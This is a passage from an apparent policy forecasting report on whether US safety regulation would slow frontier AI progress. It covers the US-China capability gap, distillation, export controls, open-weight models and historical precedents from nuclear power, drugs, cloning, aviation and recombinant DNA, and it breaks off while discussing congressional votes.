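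An outside inspector could fairly easily check whether the new model was running, but it would be harder to check what it was being used for. Anthropic could block capability teams from using the model and log every request, which would be stronger than an instruction to staff. Embedded evaluators could then compare the logs with each team's projects. But a request to clean a dataset or speed up a program might serve either a safety experiment or the next pretraining run. Evaluators would have to understand the research well enough to tell the difference, which is harder without full access, and Zvi says they have not received it.

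Company reports are an unreliable measure of how much AI development is accelerating. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A regulator that relied on such reports might lengthen the waiting period too late.

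Evaluators also need time. If Anthropic produced a new generation every 40 days, it would produce almost two during a study as long as METR's. A regulator could keep up only if it had continuous access to the company's data or the power to delay the next model until the evaluators had finished.

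## Whether progress would move to China or to less regulated developers

Opponents of strict US rules often argue that they would only give China the lead in AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei accepts a limited version of the argument. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by the length of US companies' lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

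If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models and rely heavily on American chips. A moderate slowdown is therefore unlikely to move the frontier to China. A halt of several years might, and the pace of progress would then depend largely on how many chips China could get.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and calculates how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

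The average doesn't show the large uncertainty in individual models' scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. That interval equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

Different tests also produce different estimates for the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, The Decoder reports. The UK's AI Security Institute put the same model and another Chinese one four to seven months behind and found that the gap had narrowed, since it had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

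Release dates probably understate the US lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

All these figures measure how long ago the best US models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that China may take a different amount of time to reach today's US frontier, since that depends on future chips, talent and help from AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a forecast about pacing needs to separate what China can do alone from what it gets from the United States.

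### Why the lead isn't 13 months

ChinaTalk bases its answer on estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP). The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert this into a lead of about 13 months.

The compute model from earlier in this report gives a similar figure. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, the two together grow about 11.6-fold. With equally good methods, a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth

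ln 16 / ln 11.6 ≈ 1.13 years

or 13.6 months. Each doubling of the advantage adds a little over three months.

IFP then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

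Those experiments are a weak basis for a precise number. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that distillation from R1 reduced pretraining compute several-fold on a science test, but a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks the evidence weakly suggests a several-fold saving. Small models also learn less from a strong teacher. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

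Chinese companies distil on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone.

The figures in IFP's own August report are less consistent with one another. The report puts the compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven months. By the rule above, a tenfold advantage is worth about 11 months, so stopping distillation would add only about three. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the same advantage is worth one to two years. The 6.5-month figure could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

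Some researchers think distillation matters much less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that it helps but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations.

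ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months is slightly too low, because distillation is only one way to follow a leader. It prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese companies can also copy proven methods, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and environments for much less. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of these methods, they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

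### If rules limited compute or AI-assisted research

ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two kinds of US slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI in research.

ChinaTalk argues that the US lead would shrink under such limits but probably survive, mainly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so companies can give up a lot of compute and lose fairly little capability. If US laboratories gave up half their compute, their compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead it provides would fall from 13 months to just under ten. Chinese laboratories would also have weaker US models to distill. If distillation still closed half the gap, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five.

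A lasting limit on growth threatens the US lead more than a one-time cut does. A 13-month lead is worth about 15 ECI points. If rules halved the US pace to 7 points a year while Chinese labs could sustain 14 on their own, China could move ahead in a little over two years.

Waiting periods would probably shrink the lead less. In the simple model of the research loop, a 75-day wait reduces the US pace from 14 points a year to 12 if AI assistance is modest, so a 15-point lead would last more than seven years. If AI assistance is strong, the US would advance faster than 14 points a year even with the wait. China could catch up sooner if it had an equally strong loop and no waiting period, but Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to benefit more, because they can run more copies of the best models.

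### If companies held finished models for longer

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, US companies keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Capability inside US laboratories grows as before, apart from any effect of lost revenue, but Chinese laboratories have to wait longer to learn from the newest US models. If learning from US models saves Chinese laboratories six months, and US companies hold each model for an extra six, Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The true gap would then stay about the same or widen.

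Delaying the release of US models can't push Chinese companies below the level they can reach on their own. If they can build models 13 months behind the US frontier without help, a delay much longer than that would leave Chinese models better than anything American companies sell. Outsiders might then think China had taken the lead, even though US laboratories had stronger models in-house.

Holding models back also matters less if companies can stop distillation directly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning of the company's models in 54.0% of attempts before it improved its defences and 0.2% afterwards. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic's new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% and might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue.

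Anthropic itself acknowledges that these defences may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to hide the code it writes or the tools it uses, so a rival can still learn from its programming. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

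### What could free China from following

If China had a good supply of its own chips, a US slowdown would be less likely to slow China too, but that supply still seems some way off. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on slower substitutes. By the end of 2027, American chips are expected to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

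China's other advantages can't easily replace chips. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power helps AI only if there are enough chips to use it. Researchers of Chinese origin in the United States also aren't moving to China in large numbers. Of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

China could catch up almost immediately by stealing the weights of a leading American model. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Theft would be worth more during a halt, because the stolen model would stay level with the best American model instead of soon falling behind. But China would still need chips to build something better.

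An independent discovery is the only one of these routes that could put China ahead without more chips. DeepSeek has invented several widely admired ways to save compute. But a discovery would cancel a 16-fold disadvantage only if it made each Chinese chip 16 times as productive and American companies couldn't copy it. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Most leading Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, which makes their ideas easier to copy.

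### What export controls show about limiting compute

US export controls are the closest thing to a test of a compute limit. The United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and in December 2024 it extended the ban to the fast memory those chips need.

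Chinese developers made impressive progress despite the chip restrictions. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several core tasks. According to the Atlantic Council's *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’*, DeepSeek may have trained R1 mostly on the H800, a weaker chip than the banned H100, and Chinese data centres still had tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions. The article predicted that the controls would have their full effect only when those chips needed replacing.

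The ECI gives some support to that prediction. The best Chinese score rose from about 126 in May 2024 to 145 in September 2025, or roughly 14 points a year, as fast as the US frontier. But most of that gain came before February 2025, by which time R1 had reached 139. No Chinese model surpassed o3's score of 147 by the end of the year, so the Chinese frontier gained at most about 7 points in the 11 months after R1's release. These scores are too imprecise to show that the controls caused the slowdown, and the slowdown may not have lasted. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the frontier that Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

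Kimi K3 may be stronger evidence that the export controls have gaps than that chips matter little. The White House claims that Moonshot trained it on GB300s, some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, through a cloud service in Thailand. Renting has been China's largest route to restricted chips, and it was legal until recently. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. But enforcement can work. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

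The controls therefore show that a developer can make fairly rapid progress under a compute limit it can partly evade, while it has a leader to copy. The same limit, strictly enforced at home, would probably slow American companies more, because they would have no leader to copy and inspectors could visit their data centres.

### The controls at the end of 2026

Chinese companies now have much less room to rent computing power abroad. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a US rule took effect on 19 November for certain foreign data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The Commerce Department will decide case by case, so nobody yet knows how strict the rule will be.

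The rule may already be contributing to delays. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on replacements. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

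China has other ways to get chips. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, although Beijing told its companies to hold off. They have instead bought more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits. IFP supports bills that would further restrict chipmaking equipment, write limits on chip sales into law, and require chips to report their location. It thinks tighter controls and less distillation could extend the US lead to more than two years.

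### How fast would the world frontier move if America stopped?

Even if a US halt gave China the lead, the world frontier could still advance rapidly. The table assumes that American development stops for four years while China's continues.

| Assumption about China | Time before it passes the US | World frontier's average pace over four years |
|---|---|---|
| It is 7 months behind and keeps a pace of 14 points a year | 7 months | 12 points a year |
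| It has to cover a 13-month gap by itself, at 14 points a year | 13 months | 10 points a year |
| It has to cover the same gap at 7 points a year | 26 months | 3 points a year |

If China kept its pace, the result might fall between the first two rows, because a model that had learned from American ones would be a better starting point for further research. Progress would pass the 7-point test in either case. But 14 points a year is probably too high, since China would be losing both American models to copy and access to American chips. The bottom row shows how much depends on those chips. A US halt with effective export controls could slow progress worldwide, while a halt without them might mainly change who leads.

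### China's response to calls for pacing

Beijing has shown no public interest in slowing down alongside the United States. After Amodei's September essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Beijing compared the calls to a Cold War playbook. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing has also rejected the distillation claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI.

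*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents pacing as a way to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert, told the newspaper that no company would really slow down and that each wants the others to. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Those controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they may also make China less willing to join.

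China's response is weak evidence of what it would do if the US really slowed down, because nobody has yet offered it a US slowdown. Its existing AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public rather than to training, so they would not stop its companies from continuing to train models. The US and Chinese governments now have a dialogue on AI, and IFP wants them to use it to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

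### American rivals and open-weight models

The nearest rivals of any leading American AI company are other American companies, not Chinese ones, and they are so close that a long pause by one would probably delay the frontier by only a few months. If Anthropic and OpenAI both paused, Google, Meta and xAI could continue. If a law made every US company pause, the frontier would not advance until China or another country caught up.

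Companies could also try to move development abroad, but they would still need large numbers of advanced chips. The November rule shows that the United States is willing to use export law to control what foreign data centres do with those chips. The rule currently targets Chinese customers, so Congress or the Commerce Department would have to extend it to American companies that left to avoid domestic rules.

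Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to control because no government can recall them. Developers who are exempt from US rules, or ignore them, could keep improving published models even if the original company stopped. According to CFR, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter in summer 2026 warning that "premature restrictions" on such models would push innovation offshore.

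So far, though, open-weight models have trailed the frontier. SemiAnalysis finds that the time they take to catch up with the first closed model halves with each generation. Catching up faster would spread dangerous capabilities sooner, but passing the frontier would still require large training runs, and free models bring in little money to pay for those runs. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

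The supply of new open-weight models could also shrink. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. The Trivium China Podcast discusses reports that China's commerce ministry has talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could affect how they release weights. If Beijing restricted the country's best models to domestic use, foreign developers would lose free models to build on, and American companies would find it harder to copy Chinese advances.

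## What safety rules did to the pace of other technologies

Strict safety rules have severely slowed some technologies, while others have improved quickly under them for decades. A forecaster who wants a base rate for how safety rules will affect AI progress has to take it from this history, and the result depends on which past cases the forecaster treats as comparable (the reference class).

Across five cases with very different rules, progress slowed markedly in American nuclear construction, drug development and human reproductive cloning, but continued in commercial aviation and genetic engineering. The resulting 60% base rate for slowdowns mostly reflects the choice of cases. Counting the French and South Korean nuclear programmes as separate cases lowers it to three in seven, or 43%.

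Historical examples can overstate or understate how much safety rules slow a technology. People remember nuclear power because its regulation was controversial, and seldom mention lifts or anaesthetics, which improved under safety rules without much argument. Governments also tend to be strictest with technologies that already look dangerous or unpopular, some of which would have slowed anyway. But a technology that developers abandoned early because of rules may leave almost no record.

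### Nuclear power

American utilities needed a permit to start building a reactor and a licence to run it, and regulators could demand changes in between. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. More changes followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

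| Country | Construction time | Cost per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40–60 months in the 1960s; often 150–200 by the late 1970s | About $1,000 in the 1960s; up to nearly $11,000 after 1979 |
| France (main 900-megawatt series) | 65–90 months | Rose modestly |
| South Korea | About 50–58 months, then 72–79 for the newest in the data | $3,500 for the first reactor; $1,690 by 1997; $1,762–2,061 for the newest |

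Most of these costs come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. At the median, American reactors under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the cost figures leave out interest and that the French numbers are unreliable. Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. At a 7% rate, with spending spread evenly over the project, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a five-year project and about 70% to the cost of a 14-year one. The true cost gap between American reactors before and after the accident is therefore probably wider than 2.8 times.

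Regulation was not the only cause. American utilities bought dozens of different designs from four competing suppliers, so builders could apply little of what they learned on one plant to the next. South Korea chose a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Growth in American electricity demand also slowed in the 1970s, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. Pielke cites an estimate that 72% of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs, but these include ordinary engineering and supervision as well as regulatory reviews. St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor from the same period, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

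France and South Korea had safety regulators too, so the existence of strict rules cannot explain the American result. Pielke attributes it, fairly convincingly, to regulators changing the requirements after construction had begun, in an industry where nearly every plant was already different. Not everyone agrees that better policy would have prevented the increase in costs. Grubler has argued that reactors became more expensive in both France and the United States because each generation was larger and more complex.

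The slowdown also outlasted its original causes. No new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. When a utility in Georgia built two more, Vogtle 3 and 4, they cost about $35 billion, partly because the workforce had no recent experience and many components failed their tests. The second reactor cost less and went more smoothly than the first. China increased its nuclear output almost ninefold in two decades, to 62% of the American level.

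### Drug development

Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before they sell it. They also need permission to begin human trials. The usual measure of the industry's pace is the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell estimates that this number fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's Law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

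The 2012 paper listed cautious regulators as one of four main causes and did not calculate how much of the fall was due to them. The other three were:

- new drugs had to be better than the good, cheap ones already on sale;
- companies tended to solve problems by spending more;
- researchers relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of chemicals against single biological targets.

Scannell has since focused on a scientific problem: laboratory and animal models of disease often fail to predict what a drug will do in people. This is perhaps the main bottleneck in drug research, according to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*. The timing also suggests that regulation was only part of the cause. Productivity was already falling before the 1962 law and fell fairly steadily for 60 years, whereas the rules tightened in bursts.

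Regulators can sometimes move much faster, even without new science. In 2020, companies went from the published genome of the new coronavirus to authorized vaccines in less than a year. They overlapped stages of development that they would normally run in sequence, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

Output per dollar can also make a slowdown look worse than it is. The number of new drugs approved each year fell far less than a hundredfold, because companies spent much more on research. If AI output per dollar halved every nine years, as it did for drugs, the loss would be about 7% a year. A company that quadruples its computing budget annually would make up a year's loss in about three weeks. A burden like the one on drugs would therefore matter to AI mainly once budgets stopped growing so fast.

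### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and dozens of countries, including Britain in 2001, later banned cloning to produce a child. The United States never passed a federal ban, although the Food and Drug Administration said in 1998 that anyone attempting to clone a human would need the agency's permission.

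Nearly 30 years later, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Scientists continued the research that the bans did not cover. They cloned mice, cattle, pigs, dogs and, by 2018, macaque monkeys. In 2013 a team in Oregon used cloning to make human embryonic stem cells without trying to produce a child.

Human cloning looks like the clearest success for a ban, but few people wanted it. Cloning was also extremely inefficient and dangerous. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and the team that cloned macaques placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy animals. People who want children have safer methods, and scientists who want stem cells have been able to make them from ordinary adult cells since 2007. A ban on frontier AI would have to restrain companies and governments that expect to gain a great deal from building it.

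### Commercial aviation

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have approved the design, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. Federal certification in the United States dates from the 1920s, so there is no useful period of unregulated airliners for comparison. Airliners still improved quickly under the rules. The Douglas DC-3 entered service in 1936 and carried about 21 passengers at around 200 miles an hour. By 1958, the Boeing 707 was carrying more than 100 at well over 500 miles an hour.

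Airliners have become no faster since then, but they burn less fuel and flying has become safer. Average fuel burn of new aircraft fell by about 45% between 1968 and 2014, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimates that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

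Aviation had help that other regulated industries lacked. Armed forces paid for much of the early work on jet engines, and demand for flights grew for decades. Safety rules may even have increased that demand, because fewer people would fly if they thought it was dangerous. Airliners stopped getting faster partly because of regulation, since the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, but Concorde's fuel costs and small market would have limited supersonic travel anyway.

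Amodei's comparison of AI regulation to aircraft inspections is therefore encouraging for anyone who expects rapid progress to continue, but it is weakened by the difference in speed between the two industries. Manufacturers typically spend years developing and certifying an airliner and then sell it for decades, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. An aircraft maker could easily accept a one-year review, but in AI the same review would span several generations of models.

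### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for pacing AI, because the researchers themselves asked for a pause. In 1973, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared they would accidentally create new diseases. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that researchers everywhere complied.

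About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under strict safeguards. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about six months of stopped research. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts two years, ending when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published detailed guidelines in June 1976. The counts differ partly because of what each treats as a pause, since the NIH adopted the Asilomar agreement as interim rules the day after the conference.

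The guidelines matched precautions to the suspected danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from standard laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original guidelines were binding only on research that the NIH supported. Congress never passed a law regulating the research, but the NIH paid for most work in the field, so the threat of losing a grant was a powerful incentive to comply.

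Other genetics research continued during the pause. Stern reports that new methods made reading a stretch of DNA about ten times faster, and that a team at MIT built an artificial gene. Both advances helped when gene splicing resumed, much as a compute overhang would help AI developers after a pause in training.

Research then moved at what Stern calls "an extraordinary pace". In 1978, about two years after the guidelines came out, the start-up Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria. They built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells, which spared them the strictest containment. The rules may therefore have changed the direction of research more than its speed. Berg and Singer say useful products took longer than scientists had predicted at the time of Asilomar, but they attribute the delay to the unexpected difficulty of the experiments.

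There is no good measure of what the field would have achieved without the pause, and several of these accounts come from people who ran it. Berg organized the conference with Singer and others, and Fredrickson issued the guidelines as NIH director. But the main events are well documented, and signs of lasting harm to the field are hard to find.

The rules became lighter because the feared dangers did not appear. The NIH first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated. AI rules might follow the same course if testing showed that models were safer than expected. So far, though, the incidents of 2026 have led companies to add safeguards. A forecast based on this case therefore depends on what safety research is likely to find, as well as on what the rules say.

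### What statistical studies add

Case histories can't separate a rule's effect from everything else that happened at the time. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, came closer by using a threshold in French labour law. A company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet other duties. If these duties discourage growth, companies just below 50 employees should innovate less than expected for their size.

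The share of companies that innovate dips among those just below the threshold. Other differences between companies might explain the dip, so the economists also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the total effect. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. A 5.7% reduction would slow the ECI's rise from 14 points a year to about 13.2.

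The rules reduced only incremental inventions. Radical innovation did not fall, because a company that expects a large gain will accept the cost of crossing the threshold. The evidence is mixed on whether AI rules would also largely spare major breakthroughs. An earlier study of multinational companies, which compared employment law across countries, found the opposite, with less radical innovation and no effect on incremental work. The French rules also add costs without forbidding any project, so the French study is more useful for predicting the effects of disclosure and audits than of a capability threshold.

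A much larger estimate comes from software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The number of apps that reached at least 10,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much, so the law did not simply remove unwanted apps. The paper estimates that the benefit to users would eventually fall by 32%.

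The main problem is that there were few unaffected apps to compare, because the law covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is. According to a critique from the University of Oxford (2022), Google began a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. The number of apps had started falling about two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store showed no similar collapse. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% over the year.

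The law probably had some effect. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch one. But because of the purge, the one-third figure is a poor estimate of that effect. The study is also about how many small products reach the market, and a similar law could drive out hundreds of small AI companies without slowing the few that set ECI records.

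### Can rules speed up innovation?

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could prompt companies to innovate, sometimes enough to cover the cost of complying. Economists now divide the idea into a weak version, in which rules increase innovation, and a strong version, in which they also make companies more productive. In a third, "narrow" version, flexible rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it work better than rules that prescribe a technology.

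The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental rules spur innovation, has more support than the strong version, that they also make firms more competitive. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, finds that environmental rules generally increase green innovation and that flexible rules can encourage it. The OECD calls the evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive, and across more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, the most likely result is no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) describes research by Lanoie and colleagues in which rules increased research spending but reduced business performance overall.

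Green innovation corresponds to safety research in AI, so these results suggest that rules would produce more safety research without necessarily speeding up capability gains. The two overlap when safety work makes models more reliable. The narrow version also supports capability thresholds over fixed limits on computing, since thresholds let a company meet a safety condition in whatever way works best. But a flexible rule encourages innovation only if companies know how to reach the goal, so it would not help if nobody can show that a model above the threshold is safe.

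### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Case | What the rules controlled | How they changed | Demand | Foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power (slow) | Construction and operation | Tightened, often during construction | Weakened in the 1970s | Little, because electricity markets are mostly local |
| Drugs (slow per dollar) | Human trials and sale | Tightened | Strong | Strong, but all sellers need approval |
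| Human cloning (stopped) | Any attempt to produce a child | Bans remained | Very small | Little |
| Aviation (fast) | Designs and passenger service | Tightened, mostly for new designs | Grew for decades | Strong, but all sellers need approval |
| Recombinant DNA (fast) | Certain experiments | Relaxed from the end of 1978 | Strong | Strong, under similar rules |

The need for approval before sale does not explain why some technologies slowed under safety rules and others did not, since both aircraft and drugs require it. Control of research does not explain the difference either. The gene-splicing rules applied directly to experiments, yet the field advanced quickly because the pause was short and most work could resume under known conditions.

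The stability of the rules seems more important. Aircraft makers and genetic engineers could usually find out what the rules required before they began an expensive project, whereas American reactor builders often could not. Demand also matters, because sales pay for compliance, but the drug industry shows that demand isn't enough by itself.

Foreign competition has less effect on safety rules than political arguments often imply. It did not prevent strict rules for aircraft or drugs, partly because a country can require foreign companies to meet its standards before selling there. This requirement protects domestic companies in their home market, but it would not stop a foreign laboratory from building a more capable AI model and using it elsewhere.

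There are only five cases and at least as many possible explanations, so almost any theory can be made to fit. None of the five is a digital product, and the only digital evidence here comes from the disputed study of apps. These comparisons are useful for deciding what to ask about a proposed rule, but they are weak evidence about the answers.

### Which past cases resemble frontier AI?

Frontier AI, like aviation, has strong demand and international competition. Its developers can also try changes quickly and cheaply on a small scale, an advantage that only recombinant DNA shared among the other cases. A company can copy a corrected model to all its servers in hours, while correcting a reactor under construction may require breaking up concrete.

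Computing equipment is easier to put to other uses than a half-built reactor, which earns nothing while interest accumulates. A delay would therefore be less likely to ruin an AI company financially than reactor delays were to ruin an American utility.

In other respects AI resembles nuclear power. Frontier training runs are few and expensive, and developers learn part of what they need for the next model by building the last one. If a halt lasted long enough for experienced teams to break up, progress might restart slowly, as nuclear construction did at Vogtle. A single accident could also turn the public against AI, and regulators might then apply new requirements to models already in training.

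Different rules call for different comparisons:

- Disclosure and outside testing resemble the duties on French companies or aircraft makers, which suggests a small loss of pace.
- A waiting period or a short pause resembles the limits on recombinant DNA, provided that it has an end date or clear conditions for ending.
- A capability threshold could work like an aircraft standard if regulators set the conditions in advance, or like American nuclear regulation if they kept changing them.
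- A ban resembles the one on human cloning, except that far more people would want to break it.

A forecast can change greatly with the weight on each comparison. Suppose that strict rules would have a 10% chance of pushing AI below the floor of 7 ECI points a year if they worked like aviation rules, and a 70% chance if they worked like American nuclear rules. A forecaster who thinks aviation is the right comparison with 80% confidence, and nuclear power with 20%, gets

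0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%

Reversing the weights gives 58%. The 10% and 70% are only illustrations, but people who agreed on both figures could still disagree this much because they had different histories in mind.

The text of a law can settle part of that disagreement. It may specify whether new requirements apply to a model already in training, whether the regulator has a deadline, and what evidence would loosen or tighten the limits. The nuclear case would deserve more weight under a bill that left all three questions to a future agency than under one that answered them, even if both bills set the same initial threshold.

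## Whether strict rules are likely to be passed and enforced

Strict federal limits on AI development are unlikely to become law before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or a serious incident changes the politics. Milder rules have better prospects. An overall forecast has to combine these odds with the effect of each kind of rule. It uses the earlier formula for strict rules, extended to several sets of rules:

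P(rapid) = Σ P(Rᵢ) × P(rapid | Rᵢ)

Each Rᵢ is a possible set of rules, such as disclosure duties or a ban, and Σ means adding the results for every set. The sets must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their chances add up to 100%. Each set describes the rules as enforced, which may be weaker than the ones Congress passes.

### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). They will still need Republican votes to pass most laws, and many more to overcome a veto.

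| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
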